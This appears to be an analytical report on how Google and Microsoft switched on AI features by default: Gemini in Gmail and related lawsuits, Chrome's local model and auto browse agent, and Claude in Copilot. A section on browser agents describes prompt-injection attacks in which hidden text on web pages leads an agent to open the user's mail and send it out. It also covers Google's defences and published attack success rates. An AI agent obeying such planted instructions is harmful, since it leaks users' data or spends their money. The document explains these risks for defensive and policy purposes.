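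On January 15 Google stopped selling its Gemini add-ons for businesses and put Gemini into the standard Workspace plans. The price of the Business Standard plan rose from $12 to $14 per user per month on an annual contract. Firms that had been buying the cheaper add-on for $20 saved $18 per user, while firms that did not want Gemini paid $2 more. PPC Land's *Gmail denies changing AI data settings amid user privacy backlash* notes that technology professionals criticised Google in June 2025 for offering no subscription without Gemini. An administrator could turn the features off, but this did not lower the price. Microsoft did offer its home subscribers a cheaper plan without Copilot, though it was hard to find.

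The dispute over consent began that autumn. *Thele v. Google*, a lawsuit filed on November 11, alleged that Google had secretly turned on Gemini for Gmail, Chat and Meet users around October 10. On November 20 the technology YouTuber Dave Jones warned on X that Gmail had "automatically OPTED IN" its users to let Google train AI models on their messages and attachments. His post got 7.9 million views. The security company Malwarebytes published a similar warning the same day.

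Google replied on November 21 that it had not changed anyone's settings, that smart features had existed for many years and that it did not use Gmail content to train Gemini, as quoted in BGR's *Google Does Not Read Your Gmail To Train Gemini AI Models*. A day later, Malwarebytes corrected its article and said it had contributed to "a perfect storm of misunderstanding".

In January 2026, Google expanded Gemini in Gmail, starting with English-language users in the United States. Summaries of long email threads and help with writing became free, while paying subscribers could also ask questions about their whole inbox. A new inbox view, in which Gemini picks out what matters most, went to a group of testers first. Google introduced the features in stages but still relied on the existing settings for consent.

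### Three claims that the debate merged

The warnings of November 2025 combined three claims: that Gemini reads people's mail to provide features to them, that Google changed a setting without telling anyone, and that Google trains its general models on the mail. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Gemini has to process mail to do tasks such as summarising a message, but it is less clear how much it reads and what is kept afterwards. eWeek's *Google Addresses Privacy Concerns Around Gemini in Gmail* reports that Blake Barnes, a Google vice president, said Gemini keeps nothing from the inbox once it has finished a task. This claim is too broad for company accounts, where Google keeps prompts and answers for at least 90 days, or indefinitely if administrators choose. Those answers can include sensitive details from the emails they summarise.

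Whether Google changed a setting without notice is disputed. Malwarebytes' *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* (2025) concluded in its corrected version that Google had reworded and moved existing settings. It added that Google called the features opt-in, although users' experiences seemed to vary. Google's current instructions for administrators contradict the opt-in description, listing the features as on by default outside the four regions.

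Google and its critics may both be describing the same events accurately. Suppose a user left smart features on in 2021 because she liked seeing her flights in Calendar. If Google later placed Gemini under the same setting, Gemini would have been covered without anyone asking her about it, even though Google never changed her setting. The documents from January 2025 fit this explanation, since Google was by then listing Gemini alongside flights and loyalty cards as something smart features controlled. They do not establish what happened in October. Google presumably has a record of when each account's settings changed, which could settle the question, but most users will not remember whether they ticked the box.

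The training claim has the least support. Google publicly denies it, and its contracts with business customers prohibit such training without their permission. Malwarebytes suggested the claim was true but later withdrew the suggestion. No one appears to have produced evidence for it.

Google's denial that it trains Gemini on Gmail is narrower than it sounds, and readers could easily miss that some AI features do learn from their mail. People with personal accounts can choose to share their mail with the Gemini app or Search for Personal Intelligence, or show Gemini their screen. Google's *Learn how Gemini in Gmail, Calendar, Chat, Docs, Drive, Sheets, Slides, Meet* warns that Google may then use the data to train models. Google also uses mail to improve the smart features themselves. For example, it says that processing aggregated Gmail data helped it develop Smart Compose, which suggests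 the next words of an email.

### *Thele v. Google*

The original plaintiff, a Google user from Illinois, sued in federal court in San Jose, California, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose private messages Gemini had tracked after the alleged change. *Google Hit with Data Privacy Lawsuit After ‘Secretly’ Turning On Gemini AI* summarises the complaint, which alleges that users could previously opt in to Gemini but now had to find the setting and turn it off. Until they did, the complaint alleges, Google could "exploit the entire recorded history" of their communications, which might reveal their health, finances, religion and politics.

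The suit relies on two California laws and one federal law. The California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967 prohibits wiretapping and recording confidential communications without the consent of everyone involved (Insurance Journal, 2025). California's computer fraud act covers taking or using someone's data without permission, and the federal Stored Communications Act covers unauthorised access to stored messages. Quartz's *Has Google's Gemini AI been reading your private emails?* noted that the case could test how laws written decades before language models apply to AI assistants.

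Google denied wrongdoing and, in January 2026, asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the plaintiffs did not allege that anyone had accessed their data or that they had suffered harm, according to Law360's *Thele v. Google LLC*. Judge Noel Wise agreed on July 7. An American federal court can hear a case only if the plaintiff has suffered a concrete injury. The case had two plaintiffs by then, and they had described what Gemini could have read but not what it did read. They had not noticed Gemini using their data "via targeted advertisements, personalized suggestions, or other changes in their services", as quoted in Reuters' *Google defeats consumer lawsuit over Gemini data tracking claims* (2026).

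Wise also rejected the request for an order against Google, because the plaintiffs could "eliminate any risk of future harm by disabling the feature". Vivian Wen, a lawyer whose firm defends technology companies in such cases, expects the ruling to matter for a growing number of AI privacy suits.

The ruling left open whether Google had changed the setting and whether leaving it on amounts to consent, and it showed how hard it is for a home user to get those questions heard. Google gives companies audit logs of their employees' interactions with Gemini, including in Gmail, but personal accounts do not appear to have an equivalent. Someone who suspects that Gemini has processed an old email from a doctor has no obvious way to prove it. An unrequested summary above the email might serve as evidence, and the features Google released in January 2026 made such summaries more common.

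Wise gave the plaintiffs 21 days to revise their complaint. MLex's *Gmail users file amended US claims against Google over Gemini integration* (2026) reported the revised complaint on August 18. In it, the plaintiffs again accuse Google of turning Gemini on by default while presenting it as opt-in. The court does not appear to have ruled on the revised complaint by early December.

Google trains the model, runs the mail service and designs the settings, so the plaintiffs did not have to work out which company to sue. Google also cannot blame a supplier for a fault.

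### What it costs to refuse

Consent is no simpler when a single company is in charge. A home user cannot have flights in Calendar without Gemini, because both depend on the Workspace setting. Someone who follows the usual advice and turns off all three settings also loses the inbox tabs, so promotions are mixed in with personal mail. If she turns everything back on a week later, Google has her active agreement, but she may have given it only to get the tabs back.

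There is a reasonable case for grouping the features. Each setting controls a use of data, and software has to read an email to create either a calendar entry or a Gemini summary. If every feature had its own switch, few people would finish reading the settings page. Google also reduced the bundling in 2025 by splitting the older control.

People can reasonably let software read their email for one purpose and refuse another. When software copies a departure time into a calendar, the traveller can check it against the ticket. A language model that answers questions about ten years of mail can reveal far more, make mistakes that are harder to spot and follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a message. Google already lets company administrators turn off Gemini in Gmail without changing smart features, and it could offer home users the same setting.

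Because the settings bundle Gemini with features such as inbox tabs and calendar entries, accepting them is weak evidence of consent to Gemini in particular. The evidence is weaker still where the settings are on by default, since people tend to keep defaults. Under European data law, consent is suspect when a company makes it a condition of an unrelated service. Whether a calendar entry is unrelated to an AI assistant is debatable, but inbox tabs, at least, do not need Gemini to work.

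Schools face a harsher choice, because refusing the AI could mean losing the search engine their pupils use for homework. In November 2026 Google said that student accounts would start with Gemini turned off, but a school that wants to keep Google Search has to accept the AI features built into it, such as AI-written summaries. Stanciuc (2026), in *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms*, reports that Google staff petitioned against this condition and that Los Angeles schools switched off the summaries on student laptops.

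On December 1, eight parents sued Google in federal court in Texas on behalf of 11 children. They ask the court to have Gemini removed from school products, or at least turned off unless a parent verifiably consents, and they seek no money. According to the complaint, administrators struggle to find all the switches, and some learned of changes from the press. In its statement *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the suit, accuses Google of using a monopoly in education to coerce schools. Google replies that it gives schools and educators control over the technology in their classrooms, and no court has yet tested either account.

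### People who write to Gmail users

The regional defaults protect an account's owner but not the people who write to it. If a patient in Manchester who has never turned on smart features emails a sister in Chicago, Gemini can summarise the message in the sister's inbox. Similarly, a law firm that disables Gemini for all its staff does not prevent it from summarising the firm's emails in a client's personal Gmail account. Senders could prevent this by encrypting their messages so that Google cannot read them, but few do.

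People who send email may not expect a model to combine their message with everything else in the recipient's inbox. Google can answer that recipients have always been free to show their letters to an assistant, and that mail services already scan every message for spam. But senders generally expect the spam scan and also benefit from it.

California's all-party rule could give these senders a stronger claim than the *Thele* plaintiffs have, who are account holders. In 2013 a judge in the same federal court district let a suit over Gmail's scanning for advertising go ahead, rejecting Google's argument that people who merely wrote to Gmail users had implicitly consented. But in 2014 she refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class, because what people knew about the scanning varied too much. In 2017 Google stopped using Gmail content to personalise advertising.

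Much would depend on whether a court regards Gemini as the recipient's tool or Google as an outsider listening in. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), which concerned an AI system for companies' customer calls, another judge in that district let a wiretapping claim proceed because Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, whether or not it did so. Google's promise not to train Gemini on Gmail supports treating Gemini as a tool, but its use of mail to improve smart features supports treating Google as an outsider.

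A sender could not turn Gemini off in someone else's account, so Wise's reason for refusing an order against Google would not apply. But proving an injury would be even harder, because the sender never sees the recipient's screen.

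## Gemini in Chrome: models and agents inside the browser

Chrome includes three kinds of AI under the Gemini name, each with its own default setting. Gemini Nano is a small language model that Chrome stores on the user's computer. Gemini in Chrome is an assistant that answers questions about open web pages, using larger models on Google's servers. Auto browse is an agent that clicks and types on websites to complete a task for the user.

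| | Gemini Nano (local model) | Gemini in Chrome (assistant) | Auto browse (agent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | On; Chrome downloads it to computers that qualify | On, but runs only when the user opens it | Comes with paid plans; acts only on tasks the user sets |
| First release | 2024 | 2025 | January 2026 |
| Regions | Desktop computers, including in Europe | United States, then other regions during 2026; not the EU as of June | United States; India from October 2026 |
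| How to turn it off | "On-device AI" under System in Chrome's settings | Hide the icon, or disable it as an administrator | Leave it unused, stop a task midway, or block it as an administrator |

Google opened Gemini in Chrome to all desktop users in the United States in September 2025. Canada, India and New Zealand followed in March 2026, the Asia-Pacific region in April, and Latin America, Africa and the Middle East in June, according to 9to5Google. British desktop users got it in July. Bug.hr's *Googleov Gemini stiže u Chrome, ali Europa i dalje na čekanju* reported in June that EU users still had to wait, and attributed the delay to the GDPR, the EU's main data protection law. Google kept the assistant on by default for Workspace organisations in the June expansion (Google, 2026).

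People who don't want the assistant can unpin its icon (Tech Edition, *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Canada, India and New Zealand*, 2026). When someone opens it, it can use up to ten open tabs (Rijo, *Google steers Chrome users to Gemini for product details and reviews*, 2026). If someone shares a tab containing a Google Doc, Gemini may read the entire document, not just the part in the tab (Google, *Use Gemini in Chrome*). Rijo points out that a shop learns nothing when Gemini recaps its customer reviews, which puts the shop in the same position as the BBC with Apple's news summaries.

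### The 4-gigabyte file

*Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, a May 2026 post by the computer scientist Alexander Hanff on That Privacy Guy, drew wide attention to weights.bin, a file of about 4 gigabytes that contains the parameters of Gemini Nano. Chrome had put it in a folder uninformatively named OptGuideOnDeviceModel. An Engadget reporter found the same file on a Mac and confirmed that Chrome never asks before downloading it (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*).

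Hanff could time the download precisely because macOS keeps its own log of file changes. On April 23 he created a new Chrome profile for an automated privacy audit, in which a script opened websites and nobody touched the keyboard or mouse. The next afternoon Chrome created the folder, and 14 minutes and 28 seconds later the model was in place.

According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), the model download normally starts when a website or other application first calls one of Chrome's AI functions, for example to summarise text. In a fresh profile with scam detection active, checking whether the model is available can also start the download. This may explain Hanff's result, since his script was visiting one site after another in a day-old profile. He, however, blames a feature flag for background downloads. Under either explanation, Chrome can download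 the model for someone who has never used an AI feature.

Chrome may download the model file again after a user deletes it. Hanff cites several reports of this from Windows users. According to Google's documentation, when Chrome itself removes the model, for instance because the disk is nearly full, it downloads it again only after an application requests it. But that application may be a website that uses the model without the visitor's knowledge. Turning off On-device AI in Chrome's settings removes the model and prevents further downloads, according to Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants* (2026). Brink's *Enable or Disable On-device Generative AI models in Google Chrome* shows that this setting is on by default.

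Google replied that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, and that the model powers scam detection and tools for web developers without sending data to the cloud. It said it began rolling out the off switch in February. Android Authority, which published the reply in *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026), could not find the switch on a Mac in May. Some people therefore probably had the model before they had an easy way to refuse it. 9to5Google (2026) also doubted that the download was new.

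Local processing benefits privacy because a scam detector on the PC doesn't have to send every page to Google. But the most visible AI feature in Chrome, the AI Mode button in the address bar, sends queries to Google's servers. Hanff objects that someone who knows about the local model could easily assume these queries stay on the PC. In a later post, That Privacy Guy reported that Google had removed the On-device AI setting's assurance that no data went to its servers.

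Hanff argues that the download breaches Article 5(3) of the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device. The relevant exception covers storage that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested. The rule applies even to files that contain nothing about the user. Google's best defense would be that scam protection is part of the browser people chose to install. That defense is weaker for writing aids, and Chrome works without the model. Hanff also alleges breaches of the GDPR, partly because Chrome examines the hardware to decide which computers qualify. This is his professional opinion, not a regulator's finding. His computer, which was set to Central European time, received the local model while Google was keeping the assistant out of the EU.

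Mehrotra (2026) reported in *Google quietly rewrote Chrome's AI documentation* that Google revised its help page in August to explain when Chrome downloads the model. The computer needs about 20 gigabytes of free space and an unmetered connection. The page is useful to people who already know about the model, but Chrome still does not ask users before downloading it.

Websites can now also check whether a visitor's computer can run the local model. The result depends on the computer's hardware, so it can help a site tell one visitor from another. In October, Hanff (2026) reported that around 30 of 100 leading English-language content sites were using Chrome's AI interface to recognise devices, to profile visitors for Google's advertising, or both, without the consent that EU law requires.

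### Why an agent is riskier than a summariser

When a hidden instruction misleads a summariser, the user may get a false summary, but an attacker who wants to steal data still needs a way to send it out, such as the image address used in EchoLeak. A browser agent can already send data and spend money. It works in a browser where the user is often logged in to email, shops and perhaps a bank, and those sites treat its clicks as the user's own.

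The agent also has to read pages that strangers write. Suppose a user asks it to find a cheap tent, and a review on a shop's website tells it to open the user's mail and paste the latest message into a form. The agent might obey the review, which a person would ignore. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) calls prompt injections like this the primary new threat to all browser agents and says they can appear in places such as user reviews and embedded content from other sites.

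Browsers have long limited a similar danger through the same-origin policy, which stops code on one website from reading data on another. An agent can carry data between sites despite this policy because it reads both as the user would. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, researchers at the University of Washington demonstrated this kind of data theft on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. They found the preconditions for the same attack in Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, although an attacker would still need a working prompt injection. They also warned that design choices in these browsers can let an agent read passwords that appear on the screen only as dots.

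### Google's defences

The model that plans the agent's steps has to read web pages, so Google assumes that an injection may sometimes mislead it. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed step with what the user asked for. The critic receives a description of the step but not the page, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. If the planner proposes opening the user's mail while it is shopping for a tent, the critic should veto the step. An attack that stays within the task would be harder to catch. If a review steers the agent to an overpriced tent, adding that tent to the basket would still appear to match the request.

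Parker says the arrangement draws partly on the two-model design by Debenedetti and colleagues. But Google's critic is a language model, not software with fixed rules, so it too can make mistakes.

Google also designed limits on the sites an agent can use. For each task, Chrome would sort the relevant sites into those the agent may only read and those where it may also click and type. The model would never receive content from any other site, including advertisements embedded in a page. This would restore much of the protection of the same-origin policy. As of December 2025, Google had implemented only a simpler version that tracked the sites where the agent could act. Parker explains that the company could not easily set the right limits before seeing how they affected people's tasks.

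Chrome requires the user's confirmation before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, or signs in with a saved password, which the model cannot access directly. For purchases, payments and messages, Google says only that the agent "will try to pause", because software has to recognise that a step is important. Confirmation also depends on the user's attention, and someone who has approved twenty harmless steps may well approve the next without reading it.

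Another classifier scans each page for injections while the agent works, though Google acknowledges that the classifier can't catch everything. The company offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious flaws.

### What attack tests have measured

Google attacks its own agent with automatically generated malicious websites and tracks how often the attacks succeed. Parker gives no success rates, so the best available figures come from tests of other agents.

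WASP, a 2025 benchmark by Evtimov and colleagues, planted simple, human-written instructions in realistic test websites. Depending on the model, agents began to follow them in 16 to 86 percent of cases but completed the attacker's goal in at most 17 percent. Often the agents were not competent enough to finish. Models have become much more capable since, so this accidental protection has probably weakened.

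Anthropic tested its Chrome extension in August 2025 with 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without safeguards and 11.2 percent with them. In November, Anthropic reported a rate of about 1 percent for a newer model with better safeguards, this time against an automated attacker that adapted its attempts. It said even 1 percent was a meaningful risk.

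*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, they had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini figure is not an estimate for auto browse, because the competition covered tool use, coding and general computer use and did not test Chrome's extra layers.

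Even a low success rate matters if one attack can reach many agents. If 50,000 agents read a forum thread containing an attacker's instruction and 1 percent of them followed it, the attacker would control 500 agents.

### Edge and Firefox

Microsoft introduced Copilot Mode in its Edge browser in July 2025 as an opt-in experiment. Copilot could see all open tabs with the user's permission, and Microsoft later began testing an agent that acts on websites. Edge users had to choose to turn on Copilot Mode, whereas a Gemini icon can appear in Chrome after an update without the user having chosen it.

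Firefox 148, released in February 2026, has a single switch, "Block AI enhancements", that turns off the browser's generative AI features, including any that Mozilla adds later. Users can make exceptions, for example to keep translation while blocking the chatbot sidebar. In Chrome, the setting for the local model is under System and the assistant's settings are under "AI innovations", and a future feature may have its own switch. Firefox's control is still an opt-out, so it does nothing for people who never open the settings.

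### Whether organisations should block AI browsers

In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised organisations to block AI browsers for the foreseeable future. Its reasons included prompt injection, stolen passwords, costly mistaken purchases, and employees having the browser complete their security training, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use*. APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'* reports that a UK government agency also flagged the browsers as a potential threat. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and recommended limiting the damage a successful attack can do.

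Gartner defines an AI browser as one with an AI sidebar and the ability to act on websites, according to Thurrott's *Gartner*. Chrome with auto browse has both. A company can keep Comet or Atlas off its PCs by not installing them, but many companies depend on Chrome for daily work. These companies would have to disable the AI features instead, and check after updates whether Google had added new ones.

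Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. Employees who want an agent may use one on a personal device, where their employer has no logs or controls. Google Cloud promotes auto browse to businesses by citing the critic and the site limits, but it sells the product and offers no success rates that customers could check.

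A company does not have to make the same choice for every employee. An agent that compares public web pages in a browser profile with no logins can do little harm, but one in an accounts department could approve a payment. Gartner gave its advice before Google released auto browse, so a company should test the current defences before relying on either side's view.

### Paying subscribers as the test group

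Google has released its agent, auto browse, much more slowly than the assistant. Auto browse started in January 2026 with American subscribers to Google's AI Pro and Ultra plans. On August 18, Google began giving the assistant to all Android users in the United States, but only those subscribers got the agent (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). The agent reached desktop users in India in October (Cubbins, 2026, *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India*). On December 4, Google added subscribers to its cheaper AI Plus plan in both countries (McNeal, 2026, *Chrome’s auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier*).

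Subscribers are a useful test group for finding ordinary mistakes. They probably use the agent often, and they can watch its steps in a log, take over from it or stop it. If Google counts these interventions, it has a signal of errors that Apple lacked with its news summaries.

But people who pay for AI probably don't represent all Chrome users. They probably have more practice with it and may notice sooner when an agent goes wrong. Probably few of them are children or people who rarely use computers, the groups that may be least able to judge a request for confirmation. Like other early trials, this one provides little evidence of how often attacks will succeed. The early subscribers may have had weaker protection than later users will, because Google planned to adjust the site limits after seeing how they affected real tasks.

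## Claude inside Copilot: a second developer switched on by default

Google itself trains the models behind Gemini in Chrome. Microsoft built Copilot mainly on OpenAI's models, and in September 2025 it began adding Claude models from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. At first, administrators had to turn Claude on. In January 2026 Microsoft turned it on by default for most business customers outside Europe, and it plans to do the same on December 9 for European organisations whose administrators have made no choice.

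### From Anthropic's contract to Microsoft's

The first version was for customers with paid Copilot licences who opted in through Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme. *Integration Brings Anthropic Claude AI Models to Microsoft Copilot* (Waters, 2025) reports that they could use Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 in Researcher, an agent for complex research tasks, and in Copilot Studio, where companies build their own agents.

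An organisation that opted in to Claude accepted Anthropic's commercial terms. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* quotes Microsoft's warning that its customer agreements "do not apply" to Claude. Microsoft's commitments on data location, auditing, service levels and copyright did not apply either. An employee could therefore use Claude inside a Microsoft product without the protection of the employer's contract with Microsoft.

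In November 2025 Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Virtualization Review's *As with VS Code, Microsoft Foundry Meets Claude on Its Own Terms* (2026).

Microsoft announced in its notice *Coming Soon*, published on December 8, 2025, that Anthropic had become a subprocessor and that Claude would be on by default for most commercial tenants from January 7, 2026. A new switch was due in the admin center on the day of the notice, which gave administrators 30 days, including the Christmas holidays, to opt out. The switch was off by default in the EU, the UK, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Claude was not available in government clouds.

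The default changed on one day, but the features arrived in stages. Microsoft first expected Claude to reach all Researcher users by the end of January. In February it said that "additional validation" was taking longer than planned, and in March it was still rolling Claude out.

### What subprocessor status changes

The customer instructs Microsoft, and Microsoft now instructs Anthropic, which has no separate contract with the customer for this service. Microsoft applies its Product Terms and its Data Protection Addendum, the part of the contract that governs personal data, to Claude as it does to the rest of Copilot.

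Microsoft has extended its Customer Copyright Commitment to Claude, which was not covered under the September 2025 terms. Under this commitment, Microsoft defends a business customer against copyright claims over Copilot's output and pays any damages, provided the customer used the product's built-in safeguards. If a publisher sues an advertising agency over a passage that Claude wrote in Word, the agency can now ask Microsoft to defend it.

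Microsoft lets subprocessors use data only for the services it has hired them to perform. This limit also matters commercially because Microsoft competes with Anthropic, which launched Claude Sheets and other office tools in November 2026, according to *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026).

Berry (2026) reported in *Data Risks* in January that, under the new contract, customers' data still went to Anthropic's data centres. These were mostly in Amazon's and Google's clouds and mainly in the United States, whereas Copilot's OpenAI models run in Azure. A bank that had approved Copilot because its data would stay in Microsoft's cloud therefore had to assess it again, even though its contract was still only with Microsoft.

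Which company is responsible for Claude can depend on the Microsoft product. In Foundry, a service for developers building their own applications, Microsoft names Anthropic as the data processor and the company responsible for service levels. A firm that uses Claude in both Copilot and Foundry would have to take a complaint about data lost in Copilot to Microsoft and one about data lost in Foundry to Anthropic.

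### A new model behind the same button

Microsoft checks a company's security, privacy and compliance before the company becomes a subprocessor, and monitors them afterwards. These checks concern how the company handles data, so they provide no evidence about whether a particular model will summarise a contract correctly.

Microsoft does not explain in its public description of AI subprocessors who tests a new Claude model inside Copilot, or what result would keep the model out. Anthropic tests its models before release, but Copilot adds Microsoft's instructions and the customer's documents to each request, and only Microsoft can test that combination at scale. The delay to Researcher suggests that Microsoft does some of this testing, though it did not disclose what it was validating.

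Customers who subscribe to updates to Microsoft's list of subprocessors learn that Anthropic has joined, but may not learn from the list when one Claude model replaces another, because it identifies only companies. The administrator's switch also covers Anthropic's models by company rather than individually. An organisation that tested Claude Opus 4.1 in autumn 2025 and later left the switch on has therefore accepted its successors too. The exception is models whose prompts Anthropic keeps, which have a separate setting that is off by default.

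Microsoft announces some changes in its Message Center. In April 2026, for example, Microsoft (2026) told administrators that users would be able to choose between OpenAI's models and Claude when editing presentations in PowerPoint. Administrators can learn from such a notice where a model will appear, but not which of their organisation's existing tasks it will do differently.

Suppose an accounts department uses Copilot in Excel to extract payment deadlines from supplier contracts. The old model leaves the cell blank when a date is ambiguous, while the new one fills in its best guess. The new table looks more complete, so nobody has an obvious reason to check it.

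Comparing the two models properly takes more documents than most customers could check. If the share of wrong deadlines doubled from 2 to 4 percent, a test would need about 1,100 contracts per model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Microsoft could run a test that large before the change, but a small firm could not. By the time the firm suspected a problem, it might no longer have access to the old model.

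It can also be hard to tell which model produced an answer. Microsoft says that Copilot displays an indicator when Claude is in use, but Berry (2026) found in *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* that the model behind some features is not always clear. Researcher can have one model write a report and another revise it, so a wrong sentence may have passed through two developers' models. When Office 365 for IT Pros examined Researcher's audit records in 2025, it had to identify the model by "intuition (or guesswork)".

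An employee who finds an error would normally report it to the administrator, who would report it to Microsoft. Microsoft would then have to work out whether the error came from the model, the documents Copilot retrieved or Microsoft's own instructions to the model. Anthropic can correct the model only if Microsoft passes the report on. Microsoft has published no procedure or deadline for passing on reports, although its private contract with Anthropic may contain one.

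### How the European default changed

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's contractual commitment, beyond what the law requires, to store and process eligible customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Claude was outside the boundary in January 2026, which Office 365 for IT Pros considered the likely reason European customers had to opt in.

Microsoft was careful about consent at that point, and required European organisations that had already opted in under Anthropic's terms to opt in again, because they had agreed to a different contract. Everywan's *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot* points out that a company's recorded decision could therefore have lapsed without anyone there noticing.

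Microsoft made an exception to the opt-in in the spring. In *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default*, it told European and British administrators that Claude would be on by default in Excel and PowerPoint from May 4, subject to Anthropic's capacity, and in Word in the summer. Claude would process data outside the EU Data Boundary, although Microsoft promised to encrypt the data in transit and store none of it there.

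This exception had its own setting, which Microsoft turned on by default for tenants created after March 25, 2026. Microsoft referred older tenants to the Message Center. On April 30, Microsoft (2026) announced that Claude in Word would be off by default in the same regions.

Specialists struggled to work out where Claude was on. schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Anthropic models and compliance impact in the EU* treats the general switch for Anthropic as a precondition, which would have kept Claude off in Excel and PowerPoint wherever that switch was off. Everywan thought a strict reading of Microsoft's documentation supported this view, but drew no conclusion about what had happened in older tenants. Microsoft's notice fits the opposite reading better. It describes the Excel and PowerPoint setting as on where the general switch is off, and administrators can change that setting only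 while the general switch is off. The setting would have no purpose if it also needed the general switch to be on.

Besides the use of Claude, peak demand could send data outside the EU. From April 17, Microsoft let Copilot process requests elsewhere at peak times, by default for many EU and EFTA tenants, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing*.

On November 5, Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for Copilot, promised in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that Claude's processing for EU and EFTA customers would move inside the boundary by the end of the year. He described the setting as "disabled by default in the EU and EFTA" and wrote that administrators could enable it at any time.

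By November 14, Microsoft had announced that on December 9 it would enable Claude for every EU and EFTA tenant that had not made an explicit choice (Topedia Blog, *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary*, 2026). Lamanna's description was accurate when he published it, and he had promised more details. But an administrator who read only his post would have concluded that doing nothing would keep Claude off.

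Microsoft will respect an existing choice of "All users", "No users" or "Specific users and groups". An administrator who saw in January that Claude was off and left the setting alone has apparently not made such a choice. To keep Claude off, that administrator has to select "No users" before the deadline or turn Claude off again afterwards.

Microsoft is also retiring the option to allow Claude only in the Microsoft 365 apps, and will move tenants that use it to "All users" unless they pick something else, according to erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026). A company that deliberately allowed Claude in Excel but not in Copilot's general chat will then get it in both. It will still be able to limit Claude to certain people, using a control Microsoft began introducing in late April, but not to certain programs.

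Everywan notes that the boundary excludes organisations that have bought Multi-Geo, an option for storing data in several regions, even if their tenant is in the EU. For example, a German manufacturer that bought the option for a subsidiary in Brazil cannot assume that Claude will process its data in Europe.

### The United Kingdom

British tenants will get the same default on December 9, but the EU Data Boundary won't cover them. Constantin, citing The Register, reports that Anthropic processes their data in the United States. Microsoft committed to process Copilot data within the UK by the end of 2025, but that commitment excluded Claude, according to Topedia Blog's *Reminder* (2026).

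ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* (2026) reported on December 2 that Microsoft still had not announced a commitment to process Claude data in the UK. As of December 5, British administrators who have made no choice have four days left before Claude is turned on for all their users, with processing reportedly in the US. Processing data there can be lawful, but a council that has promised residents that their data will stay in Britain would need to opt out.

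Microsoft is removing the opt-in in both the EU and the UK. At about the same time, it is removing the apparent reason for the opt-in, but only in the EU.

### An administrator who did nothing

The table compares two hypothetical companies, one in Ohio and one in Munich, that both had paid Copilot licences before September 2025. Neither company's administrator changed any Claude setting in the following 15 months. The table assumes that the Munich company received the spring notice about Excel and PowerPoint, that Anthropic had the capacity to serve it, and that the company has not bought Multi-Geo.

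| Date | Ohio | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | No Claude | No Claude |
| January 7, 2026 | Claude on; it reaches Researcher in stages, through March | No Claude |
| April and May 2026 | Users can also choose Claude in Copilot Chat, PowerPoint and Word | From May 4, Copilot can use Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, with processing outside the EU Data Boundary |
| By June 2026 | Copilot Cowork and AI in SharePoint run on Claude, with no choice of model | Those two features do not work |
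| December 9, 2026 (planned) | No change | Claude on for all users across Copilot, with processing inside the boundary once the move is complete |

At first, an employee in Ohio generally had to select Claude to use it. Microsoft planned to add it to Copilot Chat by early April as an option alongside OpenAI's models. Copilot goes back to its default model when the session ends, according to Saint Louis University's *Try Claude*. Someone who never opened the model menu might first have used Claude through SharePoint or through Cowork, which carries out tasks across several Office programs.

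The change may have been less visible in Munich. Microsoft says the Excel and PowerPoint setting allows Copilot to use Claude "by default when generating or refining content". An employee who asked for a chart in May could have received one made by Claude without choosing Claude, even though Microsoft described Claude as off by default in that region. The administrator could have discovered this only by reading the spring notice or checking the settings again.

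The December row also depends on timing, because the default changes on December 9 but Microsoft promised to move the processing by the end of 2026. The Munich company should confirm that the move has reached its tenant before relying on it.

### Model choice and the meaning of silence

Many customers will probably be glad to have Claude. The Office 365 for IT Pros writer liked its results in Researcher and planned to enable it in his own tenant, in an opt-in region. A second developer's model can also catch mistakes in a report written by the first developer's model. As of June, Claude cost nothing beyond the Copilot licence, and customers no longer had to review a second contract. But McCann (2025) wrote in *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* that the automatic activation raised important compliance questions for businesses.

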